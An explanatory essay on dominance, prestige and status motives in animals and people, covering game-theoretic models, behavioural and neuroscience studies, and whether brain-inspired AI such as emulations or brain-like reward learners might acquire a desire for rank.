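# Status and Dominance Motives in Populations of Brain-Inspired AI

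## What are status, dominance and prestige, and what is a brain-inspired AI?

Social status is an individual's rank in a group, which affects how much others attend and defer to that individual. People compete for status at school, at work and in politics, and many other social animals contest their rank through threats, fights and alliances. The psychologist Jon Maner notes in *Dominance and Prestige* that researchers have likened the desire for high rank to other basic human motives, such as the need to belong. Some researchers expect future AI systems to copy parts of the brain's design, and companies may train and run many such systems together. If the desire for status comes from how brains are built or how they learn, a machine with the same feature might develop that desire too. A population of such machines might then compete for rank, with good or bad results.

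When a senior surgeon walks into a hospital meeting and the junior doctors stop talking, they are responding to the surgeon's status. Psychologists usually distinguish two ways of gaining status. Dominance is rank that an individual gains and holds by force, threat or intimidation, as a schoolyard bully does in Maner's example. Prestige is rank that others confer freely, usually for skill, knowledge or generosity, as when team-mates look up to their best player. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* adopts the definitions of the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, who argue that people defer to a skilled person partly to get close enough to learn from them. A manager can have either kind of rank, since her staff may obey because she can sack them or work late because they would hate to let her down.

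Authors use some of these terms differently. Maner reports that social psychologists often reserve "status" for the respect a person receives and use "power" for control over resources, such as a chief executive's control of a budget. *You have no power here!*, a recent psychology paper, uses "status" more broadly to mean rank within a hierarchy. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* treats dominance and prestige as distinct and largely independent strategies, but cites work that disagrees. In his essay *Social status part 2/2*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, regards them as two caricatures of common interactions. They don't cover everything. He points out that an employee who flatters the boss in a calculated bid for favours is acting out of neither fear nor admiration.

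A dominance hierarchy is the set of settled relations in a group that determine who yields to whom. For example, when three dogs share a house, the oldest may eat first while the other two wait and no longer growl about it. These relations hold between pairs, so they need not form a single ranking from top to bottom. Byrnes mentions, as an anecdote, an online claim that hens often form loops, in which the first pecks the second, the second pecks the third and the third pecks the first. The definition allows such loops.

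### Why rank is positional

A positional good is something whose value depends on having more of it than others, so not everyone can gain at once. Rank is the clearest example. If the person ranked seventh in a group of ten climbs to fourth, she gains three places, and the people who were fourth, fifth and sixth each lose one. Gains and losses cancel in any reshuffle because the ranks from 1 to 10 always add up to 55.

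Byrnes makes a similar point using shares instead of ladders. In his toy model, two people who must make a joint decision divide the "leading" between them, and their shares must add up to 100%. If both want 60%, they have a conflict. They also have one if Alice wants 90% and Beth wants 20%, although Beth isn't trying to overtake Alice. So one person's extra influence comes out of the other's share even when they agree on who should lead more.

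The number of places in a ranking is fixed, but competing for them can produce something useful. If ten programmers compete to be known for fixing the most faults in a shared program, they still have only ten places to divide, but they all get a better program. Ten guests who compete to arrive in the most expensive car spend money without producing anything the group can use. The places are also fixed only within a single ranking, and people belong to several, so someone who comes last at chess may be the best singer in the choir.

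### Reward functions and learned wants

A reward function is the part of a learning system that scores events as good or bad and so shapes what the system comes to want. Innate drives are the terms in that function that are present before any learning. In *New version of Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes gives pain (bad) and eating when hungry (good) as human examples, and argues that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from such drives.

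The "indirectly" is where reward and want come apart. Take an agent that keeps meeting a rival at a feeding place. Each time the rival steps aside, the agent eats, and its reward function scores the meal as 1. The function has no term for a rival stepping aside. The agent, however, also keeps a learned estimate V of how good it is when the rival steps aside, and after each meeting it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward r that followed:

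V ← V + α(r − V)

Here α, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. With α at 0.5 and V starting at zero, three meals take the estimate to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The agent will now work to make the rival give way. It has learned this want, which nobody programmed and which does not appear in the reward function.

If the food stops coming, r falls to 0 and the same rule halves the estimate at each meeting, to about 0.44 and then 0.22. An innate drive would not fade like this, because the rank itself would be rewarding. Real brains and AI systems are far more complicated than this rule, and how fast learned wants fade in them is an open question.

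### Three sources of ranked behaviour

Byrnes uses cliffs to distinguish what evolution supplies from what people learn in their lifetimes. People stay back from the edge because they know what a fall would do to them and because they have an inborn fear of heights. Usually both kinds of reason apply, but people avoid loaded guns only because they have learned to, and many avoid large harmless spiders out of inborn fear alone.

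Ranked behaviour could likewise come from an innate drive, meaning a term in the reward function that makes rank, or something close to it, feel good in itself. Byrnes doubts that humans have a drive to lead as such. He suspects that they have drives to feel liked or admired and to feel feared, and he has since used the name Approval Reward for a proposed innate reward that people feel when someone who matters to them thinks well of them. Ranked behaviour could also come from a motive that the individual learned because rank has brought benefits, as in the feeding example.

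It could also come from a convention, a stable pattern of who yields to whom that can exist without anyone having a status motive. Suppose two robots often meet at a narrow door. If one goes first and the other waits, the first scores 2 and the other 0. If both wait, they lose time and score 1 each. If both push, they collide and lose 5 each. A robot that expects the other to push does best to wait (0 beats −5), and a robot that expects the other to wait does best to push (2 beats 1). There are therefore two stable patterns, one for each robot going first, and whichever one the pair settles into will tend to last. An observer would see one robot regularly give way to the other, though both are only trying to get through the door.

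Human deference can work in much the same way. Byrnes says that if he sat next to Kim Kardashian on an aeroplane, he would probably be unusually deferential, although he does not care about her, want to impress her or have anything to gain from her. He would defer because he would expect her to expect it, and he dislikes scenes. He compares the general problem to the economist Thomas Schelling's bargaining games, in which both sides do better if they share an understanding of who gets how much, and many different understandings would work. Such a convention still depends on motives, such as avoiding a collision or a quarrel, but it does not require a desire for rank.

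### The test for a status motive

A status motive is a desire for rank itself. An agent has one only if it will give up something else for rank that brings it no further benefit. To test for this, an experimenter could let an agent choose between 10 coins with second place and 8 coins with first place, where the place has no effect on later prizes, deference or offers. An agent that takes the 8 coins has given up two coins for first place. The experimenter could then widen the gap until the agent switches to second place, which gives a rough estimate, in coins, of how much it wants first place.

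Huberman, Loch and Önçüler ran an experiment of this form with people. Participants played a two-stage game in which they competed for a risky, all-or-nothing prize. They valued status independently of any monetary consequence and would trade some material gain for it. The published version, *Status as a Valued Resource*, found the same in participants from five national cultures, although the strength of the striving varied a good deal between them. The result rules out money won in the game as the explanation. But people bring lifelong habits into the laboratory, and esteem that earns nothing in the game has often earned them something outside it. The finding is therefore good evidence that people want status, but it's only weak evidence about where that desire comes from.

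That limit applies to the test in general, because an innate drive passes it and so does a learned want, for as long as the learned value lasts. An agent that pursues rank purely as a means, and understands that rank no longer brings any benefit, should drop the pursuit at once and fail. The door robots also fail, because neither will give up more to go first than going first is worth. To tell an innate drive from a learned want, an experimenter has to test whether the want fades after long experience of rank without benefit, or whether it appears in individuals who never benefited from rank.

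Ranked behaviour alone is not enough to identify the motives behind it. *By Reverence, Not Fear* cites observations of baboons in which higher-ranking females ate 30% more than lower-ranking ones. A female who fights for rank may want the rank itself, the food, or both, and her behaviour would look the same in each case. A subordinate who badly wants to rise but fears a beating may also look exactly like one who is content. The same caution will apply to AI agents that sort themselves into leaders and followers.

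### Three things called brain-inspired

A brain-inspired AI copies some of the brain's structure, learning rules or drives. The label covers projects with little in common, and they differ in where a status motive could come from.

An emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes it from a simulation, which only has to match the outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might write just like them, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the stored memory, or report that there was none, because it reproduces the inner causes of the behaviour at some chosen level of detail. A faithful emulation of a person would therefore have whatever status motive that person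 had, without an engineer having to add it.

No such thing exists for humans, and the fruit fly best shows how far the work has got. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe a complete wiring map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, took a similar map from a female and ran it as 172,433 simulated neurons in a virtual body, with no training. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, but only 18% when the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which, so the wiring matters. However, only seven of the 15 known pathways they tested met criteria set in advance. Some failures were traced to things a wiring map leaves out, such as electrical connections between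 cells and the brain's ongoing background activity.

The general reason, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), is that a map of this type records how many connections two neurons share but omits their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells. He wrote of a wave of virtual-fly demonstrations that "we have not uploaded flies". The company Eon Systems claims a full fly emulation in a simulated body and plans to emulate a mouse within two years, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had not released the part that joins brain to body. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) reports estimates of three to eight years for full fly and zebrafish emulations and puts a human one a few decades away.

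Another approach copies how the brain learns but not its particular contents. According to Byrnes, more than 90% of the brain "learns from scratch", and a small, mostly hardwired remainder supplies the rewards that steer the learning. An AI built this way would have a large learning system and a reward function that its designers write. They could reward rank, approval, or neither. Even without a reward for rank, the system might learn to want it if having it kept leading to other rewards.

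Parts of this design already exist, but the whole does not. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system as partly an echo of the brain's replay of memories and its dopamine-based learning. It also says that game-playing and robotics programs use model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward and plans with an internal model of the world. Byrnes calls the brain's version of this algorithm "yet-to-be-invented". According to the Asterisk essay, no current AI can learn fully continuously, and developers do not train large language models in this way. Many AI researchers think developers will never need to. If those researchers are right, this kind of brain-inspired AI may remain a minority interest.

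Neuromorphic chips, which already exist, are brain-inspired only as hardware. Their circuits imitate neurons that send brief electrical pulses, a design often used to save energy. *FPGAFly* (2026) cites a 2025 simulation of the fly's wiring on Loihi 2, a research chip made by Intel. *FPGAFly* puts a fly network of 166,700 neurons on a single FPGA, a general-purpose chip that engineers can reconfigure for each job, so much the same network can run on very different machines. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) lists efficient neuromorphic computing and learning architectures as separate problems. A neuromorphic chip could run an emulation, a learner with a designer's reward function or a program that counts cars, and the choice of chip would not by itself give any of them a motive to seek rank.

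## Why do people and other social animals compete for rank?

In 1922 the Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe reported that in any pair of hens in a flock, one pecked the other without being pecked back. The phrase "pecking order" comes from his work. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich report in *Dominance in Humans* (2022) that pairwise relations like these often form a single ranking, and that biologists have found such rankings in a very wide range of species, including chimpanzees, bonobos and people.

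### Why a settled order saves both sides a fight

A low-ranking hen often does better by putting up with the pecking than by fighting back. Suppose two hens want the same worm, which is worth 10 units to either of them, and each loses 3 units in energy and wounds if they fight. The weaker hen wins one fight in five, so her expected gain from fighting is 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, and she does better to walk away with nothing. The stronger hen's expected gain from fighting is 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5, but she gets the full 10 if her rival steps aside. A settled order therefore leaves the weaker hen one unit better off than fighting would, and the stronger hen five.

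A fight is worth it only if p × V > C, where p is the animal's chance of winning, V is the value of the prize to it and C is what it loses by fighting. With these numbers, a hen needs more than a 30% chance of winning. The rule also helps predict when a rank order will break down. To a starving hen the worm may be worth 20, so she should now fight a stronger rival even with a 20% chance of winning, since 0.2 × 20 − 3 = 1. Rank orders are most stable when low-ranking animals can find food elsewhere.

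Biologists study such contests with the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals meet over a resource and each either fights for all of it or accepts a peaceful division. Zeng and colleagues point out that in this model natural selection can favour animals that use even an arbitrary difference to decide who gives way. If every animal lets the first to arrive keep the food, none wastes energy on fights, and animals that always fight do worse. Animals can also use age, time spent in the group or inherited rank in the same way, which makes rank of this sort a convention about who goes first.

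Past fights can settle the order too. Winning a fight can make an animal more likely to win its next one, and losing can make it less likely. Biologists have observed these winner and loser effects in animals as different as crickets and fish. To measure them, experimenters have to control who wins the first fight, for instance by matching an animal with a much bigger or smaller opponent. Otherwise, an animal might win both fights because it is strong. The later fight should also be against a stranger, because an animal that backs off from a rival that beat it may only remember that rival, whereas a loser effect makes it more likely to back off from any opponent.

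These effects can produce a ranking among equals. Suppose four fish of the same size and strength each expect to win half their fights, and each fights only when it puts its chances above 30%. Each defeat lowers a fish's expectation by 15 points, and each win raises it by 15. A fish that happens to lose its first two fights then expects to win only 20%, so it gives way to the next rival without a fight and never learns that it is as strong as the others. A fish that happens to win its first two expects to win 80% and keeps fighting, so the group ends up with a clear top and bottom.

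The hens can form a ranking without a status motive, because wanting worms and wanting to avoid wounds is enough. But once a ranking exists, the animals at the top get more of what they compete for, and Zeng and colleagues expect natural selection to favour whatever helps an animal reach the top. They report that high-ranking chimpanzees and bonobos have better access to food and mates, and more offspring in the long run.

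Why natural selection favoured a behaviour is a different question from what the animal wants when it behaves that way. People like sugar because their ancestors needed energy, but a child eating a biscuit isn't thinking about energy. Likewise, selection could have made animals compete for rank by giving them a desire for rank itself, or by giving them only an appetite for food and mates, a fear of injury and an ability to judge a rival's strength.

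### How admiration can pay for learning

Young cooks work long hours for little money in a famous chef's kitchen, and fear of injury doesn't explain why. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White's *The evolution of prestige* (2001) proposes an explanation that starts from the fact that people depend on skills they learn from others.

A teenager in a band of hunters who wants to make arrow poison could experiment, which would be slow and dangerous, or he could copy somebody. Some people's arrows kill and others' don't, so it matters whom he copies. One theory is that natural selection therefore favoured learners who could identify and copy the most successful people around them.

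A learner needs to spend long periods close to an expert to see which root goes in first, ask what went wrong with his own batch and notice steps that the expert no longer thinks about. The expert's time is limited and other people want it too, so the learner has to offer something in return, such as praise, gifts, help with chores or agreement in an argument. Henrich and Gil-White write that learners evolved dispositions to "sycophantically ingratiate themselves" with the experts they choose to copy. Prestige is the rank that experts hold because many people offer them these things in exchange for their time.

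A learner who cannot judge directly who is knowledgeable may still notice whom others respect and learn from them. This saves effort but can lead to mistakes. *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy* (Cheng, 2020) reviews evidence that people adopt a prestigious person's beliefs even on matters outside that person's expertise. For example, they may give weight to a footballer's opinion of a diet.

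Knowledge also differs from a worm in two ways. It's hard to take by force, because an expert under threat can leave out a step, and the expert still has it after sharing it. The learner and the expert can therefore both benefit, so we should expect people to seek out those with prestige, whereas they avoid those with dominance. Rank is still positional, but the competition for it leaves more people able to make poison.

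Researchers have usually treated prestige as unique to humans, but Lee and Yamamoto (2023), in their review *The Evolution of Prestige*, collect some evidence that other animals may have it too. In several experiments, researchers taught one or two members of a group a trick that produced food. Other members then groomed the skilled animals more or approached them more often, and in a study of lemurs the change lasted after the experiment ended. In other work, chimpanzees preferred to learn from older and more experienced individuals.

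Lee and Yamamoto don't claim that grooming and company amount to prestige. A monkey may sit next to a skilled neighbour because food often appears there. They propose teaching an animal to open a puzzle box, then checking whether others copy it and also follow its lead in group decisions. If others did both, that would be much closer to what the theory means by prestige.

### Does force earn status, or only usefulness?

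Nobody observed prestige evolving, so evidence for the theory has to come from how people behave now. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, in *Two Ways to the Top* (2013), tested whether dominance and prestige both work within the same group. They put 191 students at the University of British Columbia into 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, with a $5 bonus for every member if the group scored well. Afterwards the students rated one another on dominance, with items such as "I'm afraid of him/her", and on prestige, with items such as "I respect and admire him/her".

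The researchers measured influence in three ways. Group members rated one another's influence, two outside observers rated it from video, and the researchers calculated how close the group's final ranking came to each student's private one. Both dominance and prestige went with influence on every measure, but by very different amounts:

| Measure of influence | Correlation with dominance | Correlation with prestige |
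|---|---|---|
| Ratings by group members | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Ratings by outside observers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of group's ranking to own | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Dominance and prestige were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one), which suggests that they are separate things. Group members tended to like those with prestige (0.73), but how much they liked someone had almost nothing to do with that person's dominance (−0.06).

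The bottom row deserves the closest attention. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the differences between people. The larger figures come from ratings that students made after the task, and leading a discussion may itself make someone seem more forceful or more admirable. The bottom row has its own weakness, since a student whose private ranking happened to be near the group's average would look influential without persuading anyone. Cheng and colleagues accept that their design can't establish causation.

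In their second study, 59 other students watched six 20-second clips of three people from one of these groups while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. After the researchers adjusted for how long each person spoke and where they sat, an extra point of dominance on the viewer's rating scale was associated with 1.60 more seconds of gaze over the two minutes, and an extra point of prestige with 1.94 more seconds. Sitting in the middle seat added about six seconds. The clips showed only 12 people, and the researchers had picked groups whose members differed sharply. Attention is also an ambiguous sign of rank, because we watch people we fear as well as people we admire.

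A pushy student might get his way in a short discussion, but people may not think more highly of him for it. *Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020) used judgements from 2,751 people in 14 countries about how 240 traits, acts and events, such as physical strength, charity work or meanness, would affect a man's or a woman's status. A separate sample of 515 Americans judged what each item revealed about a person's ability and willingness to benefit others and to harm them.

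Each of the four qualities, taken alone, was associated with higher status. The researchers then put all four into one statistical model to estimate each quality's association with status after accounting for the others. The two benefit qualities had estimates between 0.28 and 0.60. The ability to harm had estimates of 0.11 for men and 0.06 for women, and the willingness to harm had estimates of 0.06 and −0.01. Of these harm estimates, only the 0.11 was reliably above zero. Durkee and colleagues conclude that being dangerous rarely earns status unless it also makes a person useful, as it might in someone who defends the group. Being known as a thief, as dirty or as mean lowers a person's standing, according to UT Austin's *Social Status Helped and Hindered by the Same Behaviors and Traits Worldwide*.

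Cheng, Tracy and Henrich, in *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies* (2021), objected that the four qualities overlap too much for the model to separate them, since several pairs had correlations of 0.80 or more. They merged the two harm ratings into one measure and the two benefit ratings into another, then reran the model. Harm now scored 0.18 for men and 0.04 for women, though the women's score was not reliably above zero. Benefit scored 0.78 for men and 0.87 for women. When they used only the ability ratings, harm counted for both sexes (0.26 for men and 0.14 for women).

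Durkee and his co-authors replied in *Status foundations* that they had dealt with the overlap in several ways and still found benefits more important. Even in the critics' merged model, men's status depends about four times as much on being useful as on being dangerous, and the ratio is far higher for women. The gap between the camps is now narrow, but they still disagree about whether the capacity to harm independently adds to status.

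I think the studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Durkee's raters judged how a trait affects a person's standing with others, while Cheng's groups showed who swayed a decision. A bully can sway a group's decision even if everyone in the group loses respect for the bully.

In the preprint *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) asked 496 people in four rural Colombian communities to pick out, from photographs, the neighbours they saw as prestigious or dominant and those they trusted, liked or feared. The same people then played three games in which they could give coins to particular neighbours, take coins from them, or pay to reduce a neighbour's coins. Players knew whose coins their choices would affect, but nobody learned who had made which choice.

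People gave more to neighbours they saw as prestigious, and took from them and punished them less. In three of the four communities, people were also somewhat more likely to befriend and give to neighbours they saw as dominant. But they feared, distrusted and punished such neighbours more and, except in the coastal community, took more from them. Overall, people with more dominant reputations ended up with fewer coins from other people's choices. Dominant people may also have been buying support, since in three communities they gave more to those who saw them as dominant.

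A dominant person relies on fear of reprisal, and the secrecy of the games removed that fear. The results therefore show what neighbours would do to a bully if they could get away with it, which in daily life they often can't. Punishment was also rare. In each community, players paid to reduce someone's coins in between 0.5% and 1.4% of all possible pairings.

### Do people want rank for itself?

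Prestige brought these villagers trust, friends and coins, so it is hard to tell whether people want rank itself or only its benefits. Psychologists disagree about whether the desire for status is a basic human motive. Some think it is, and point out that high rank has helped members of many social species survive and breed. Others doubt it, and can cite several well-known lists of basic human motives that leave status out.

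Cheng reports that in many foraging societies, a successful hunter has no right to decide who gets the meat, and his family gets no larger share than others. Elected leaders among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, do not take a larger share either. These hunters and leaders appear to work hard for standing that brings them no extra food.

A hunter may gain more than food. Among the Tsimane, men with prestige have more children within marriage and more affairs, and fewer of their children die. A hunter might work hard for any of these gains, or just to feed his neighbours, so his hard work alone doesn't show that he wants status.

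The most direct evidence that people value status for its own sake is still the game that Huberman, Loch and Önçüler ran, in which players paid for status that earned them nothing further. The game doesn't show whether the players wanted to do better than others or wanted others to look up to them, and a person can want one without the other. An experimenter could distinguish the two by telling each player their own rank in private and seeing whether they would still pay for a higher one.

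The evolutionary argument can't establish whether people compete for rank because of an innate drive or because they learn that rank is rewarding. If high rank brought our ancestors food and mates over many generations, an innate drive for rank could have spread. But if rank also reliably brings benefits within each person's lifetime, an ordinary ability to learn from rewards might have been enough to make people seek it.

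### Why some animals and groups compete less

Whatever the source of the motive, competition for rank is much fiercer in some settings than in others. An animal that lives alone has little use for rank. An adult tiger spends most of its time on its own range and seldom meets the same rival often enough to form a settled dominance relation. In the hen example, a settled order saved the pair 6 units per meeting, so 100 meetings would save them 600 and a single meeting almost nothing. Tigers still fight over territory and mates, so an animal can evidently be intelligent and competitive without living in a ranking.

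Zeng and colleagues describe two limits on how much a dominant individual can take from others in its group. It may need its subordinates to groom it, share food with it or help it in fights, and they can stop doing so. Subordinates can also leave, and foraging people had plenty of places to go because marriage, gift-giving and shared rituals linked each band to others nearby.

Subordinates can also join forces. Zeng and colleagues draw on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's studies of how small foraging societies restrain would-be bullies. Band members watch for early signs, such as giving orders or being selfish with food. They respond with criticism, then ridicule, then exclusion, and in extreme cases they kill the offender. Researchers call this levelling. Other primates also form alliances against overbearing leaders, but Cheng notes that human alliances are larger, last longer and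 work better. Language probably helps people plan together, and weapons make a strong man vulnerable to weaker ones.

Levelling is hard because whoever speaks up first takes most of the risk of reprisal, while everyone benefits afterwards, so each person would rather someone else went first. A dominant individual can make levelling harder by withholding information, using allies against critics and setting subordinates against one another. These obstacles may help explain why tyrants are common even though few people like them.

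Influence gained by force tends to fade even without open revolt. In a study of student project teams that Cheng reviews, dominant members had considerable influence when the teams formed but had lost it by about the fourth week, although their team-mates still saw them as dominant. The influence of members with prestige grew over the four months of the study. Groups in the moon-landing experiment met for only 20 minutes, so the experiment may have measured dominance when it was most effective.

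Cheng reports that prestige can also provoke envy and even hostility when others think it is undeserved, or when one person's success doesn't benefit anyone else. But she found no equivalent of the alliances that form to bring down a bully.

Egalitarian foragers still have some desire for rank. If nobody in the band ever tried to dominate, nobody would need to watch for it. The people who do the levelling may also care about their own rank, and prefer equality to ranking below somebody else. Levelling discourages bullying without removing the desire for rank. Someone with a strong status motive who would lose his friends by bullying has a good reason to become an excellent hunter instead.

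A troop of wild baboons in Kenya, described by Robert Sapolsky and Lisa Share in 2004, suggests how long such differences between groups can last. In the 1980s the troop's most aggressive males took to feeding at a rubbish dump near a tourist lodge, where they caught tuberculosis from infected meat and died. The males who remained were gentler. Male baboons normally leave the troop of their birth at adolescence and join another, so within about a decade males from other troops had replaced all the survivors. Yet the troop was still unusually mild. The males had a ranking, but those at the top harassed the lowest males less than in other troops, and males and females groomed each other more.

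Sapolsky and Share suspected that the troop's females were friendlier to newcomers than females elsewhere, and that this calmed the newcomers. The evidence comes from one accident in one troop, and gentler males may have been more likely to join or stay. But if Sapolsky and Share are right, males with ordinary baboon drives and upbringing competed less harshly because of how the troop treated them when they arrived.

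## How does the brain register rank and reward doing better than others?

A male baboon that joins a new troop has to learn who gives way to whom and judge at each meeting whether to stand his ground. His brain must store what he learns about the others and turn a win or a defeat into a reason to act differently next time. Neuroscientists have looked for the mechanisms behind both abilities in mice, monkeys and people. Most of the evidence about cause comes from mice, because researchers can alter a circuit in a mouse's brain and see whether the animal's rank changes.

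### Changing a mouse's rank from inside its brain

The usual contest for mice is the tube test. Two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends, and each tries to get out by pushing the other backwards. *Regulation of social interaction in mice by a frontostriatal circuit* describes a version in which researchers test every mouse in a cage against every other and rank them by wins. In a cage of four, a mouse that wins all three of its contests ranks first.

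In 2011 Wang and colleagues compared the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to direct behaviour, in dominant and subordinate mice. According to *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates*, certain cells there received larger excitatory signals in dominant mice. Strong connections might help a mouse to win, or winning might strengthen its connections, so the researchers altered the connections directly. They used a virus to make the cells produce more of a receptor that picks up excitatory signals, and the treated mice became dominant, while mice given a second virus that weakened the same connections became subordinate. A 2024 review, *Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance behavior*, adds that the mice that rose had been subordinate before treatment and those that fell had been dominant.

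Zhou and colleagues (2017) recorded from the same region during tube tests. Cells there fired faster when a mouse pushed or resisted, but not when it retreated. The prefrontal cortex also receives signals from the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* reports that winning strengthens this connection. Researchers then made the connection sensitive to light and activated it through an optical fibre, which made mice win and raised their rank. Rapid pulses, which strengthen a connection for some time afterwards, raised a mouse's rank, while slow pulses, which weaken it, lowered its rank. If winning strengthens the connection and a stronger connection makes winning more likely, this could help explain why animals that win one fight tend to win the next.

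These experiments show that the strength of the circuit affects rank, but not what the mouse wants. As with the two hens, whether a fight is worthwhile depends on the odds of winning, the prize, and the effort and risk involved. A stronger prefrontal connection might make a mouse expect to win more often, want to get out of the tube more, or mind the shoving less. Any of these would make it keep pushing, even without a desire for rank. To find a status motive, an experimenter would have to see whether the stimulated mouse would give up something, such as food, to beat a rival when winning brought no other benefit. The tube test can't show this because the winner also gets out of the tube.

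The circuit doesn't seem to work by making mice more violent either. *Prefrontal Cortex and Social Cognition in Mouse and Man*, a 2015 review, reports that stimulating the medial prefrontal cortex with light reduces aggression. A mouse wins the tube test by not backing off, which it can do without biting.

*Behavioral tests for the assessment of social hierarchy in mice*, a 2025 review, describes experiments in which silencing parvalbumin neurons in the prefrontal cortex made mice more competitive, while silencing VIP neurons there made them less so. In *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit*, Nelson, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) set unfamiliar male mice to compete. They found that the mediodorsal thalamus receives signals from the basal forebrain and from the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to evaluate options, and sends signals to the rear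 part of the anterior cingulate cortex. This pathway grew stronger in males that gained high rank and weaker in those that ended up low.

The growth and decline are correlations, but other experiments have altered the thalamus directly. Damaging it slowed the formation of a hierarchy, and raising or lowering its activity changed how often mice won. According to *Atypical social behaviors in mouse models for Rett syndrome*, a review from April 2026, the thalamic signals inhibit the main excitatory cells of the cingulate region in high-ranking mice. High rank therefore goes with stronger excitation in one part of the frontal cortex and stronger inhibition in another, so it doesn't correspond to a single level of frontal activity. Much of this work also used only males, and a caged mouse has only a few rivals, which it can't get away from.

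Some prefrontal cells connect to the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to food, money and other rewards. In recordings, these cells were more active when a mouse pushed against a partner that outranked it, but the recordings don't show whether the mouse found the contest rewarding, alarming or simply hard.

### How monkeys and people represent rank

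Monkeys can recognise an individual's rank from its face. In 2018 Munuera and colleagues recorded from single cells in monkeys' amygdala, a brain structure that helps animals learn which things predict good or bad outcomes. According to *Functions of primate amygdala neurons in economic decisions and social decision simulation*, the cells represented the rank of a pictured monkey the same way they represented the reward value of images unrelated to other monkeys. Cells in the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex did not represent rank in this way.

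This finding does not show that rank itself is rewarding to a monkey, because the rank in question belonged to another monkey. A high-ranking neighbour affects how much a monkey eats and how often it gets hurt, so the neighbour's face predicts outcomes much as an image that comes before a drink of juice does. The amygdala could learn both associations in the same way.

An earlier experiment by Deaner and colleagues measured how much juice monkeys would give up to see pictures of other monkeys. Each monkey chose between a fixed amount of juice and a varying amount that came with a picture. If it was equally happy with 10 drops alone and 8 drops plus the picture, then seeing the picture was worth 2 drops. Male monkeys valued pictures of dominant males more highly than pictures of subordinates, according to *Neuronal Circuits for Social Decision-Making and Their Clinical Implications*. This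 is almost the test for a status motive, with juice in place of coins. However, the monkeys gave up juice to see dominant males, not to gain rank, and a monkey may want to keep an eye on a dangerous neighbour without wanting his position.

Other regions seem to encode rank and juice separately. In the orbitofrontal cortex, single cells responded to the amount of juice or to the value of the picture, but not to both. In the striatum, largely different cells responded to a pictured monkey's rank and to juice. The idea that the brain converts rank and food into a common currency therefore has support from the amygdala, but much less from single cells elsewhere.

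Human studies mostly use functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen as a rough sign of which brain regions are more active. In 2008 Zink and colleagues scanned 24 people as they interacted with players who ranked above or below them. The amygdala responded when ranks could still change, possibly because a settled ranking needs less attention.

Kumaran, Melo and Duzel (2012), in *The Emergence and Representation of Knowledge about Social and Nonsocial Hierarchies*, had 25 people learn a ranking of people and a ranking of non-social items. Activity in the amygdala followed their progress only on the ranking of people, while the hippocampus, which is important for memory, was involved in learning both. The brain may therefore handle social rank partly with the same machinery it uses to put other things in order. Someone who learns that Ann outranks Bill and Bill outranks Carol can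 work out that Ann outranks Carol, just as she could with the heights of mountains.

In a second experiment, reported in *Computations Underlying Social Hierarchy Learning* (2016), Kumaran, Banino and colleagues had participants learn about a hierarchy that concerned themselves and one that concerned another person. The medial prefrontal cortex was selectively involved in updating participants' knowledge of their own hierarchy. The amygdala and hippocampus carried information about people's rank in both hierarchies, even in a task that didn't require it, and both regions responded more strongly to people of lower rank.

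The same study also reported that prefrontal activity varied with people's rank in the participants' own hierarchy (p = 0.036), but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The p-value comes from a one-sided test on 28 people, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.07. The researchers found no such relation for the other person's hierarchy, but finding a significant result in only one condition does not establish that the conditions differ.

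These scans can't show that the active regions are necessary for grasping rank, because the researchers didn't alter those regions. *Upward and downward comparisons across monetary and status domains* (Yaple and Yu, 2020) cites studies that come closer to showing this, in which patients with damage to several parts of the prefrontal cortex were worse at judging other people's status. This evidence is less precise than that from the mouse experiments, because injuries are rarely confined to one region and researchers don't choose where they occur. But it points to the same part of the brain.

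### The same pay, a different response

A person can know her rank without caring about it. To test whether doing better than someone else is rewarding in itself, a researcher has to hold a person's own earnings constant and vary only the other person's.

Fliessbach and colleagues (2007), in *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum*, scanned pairs of men in adjacent scanners. Both men simultaneously estimated the number of dots on a screen and earned money for correct answers. The payments varied, so a man might earn 60 in one round while his partner earned 30, and 60 in another while his partner earned 120. His ventral striatum responded more strongly to the same payment when he earned more than his partner, as HealthDay reported at the time in *Social Comparison Important in Brain's Reward Processing*.

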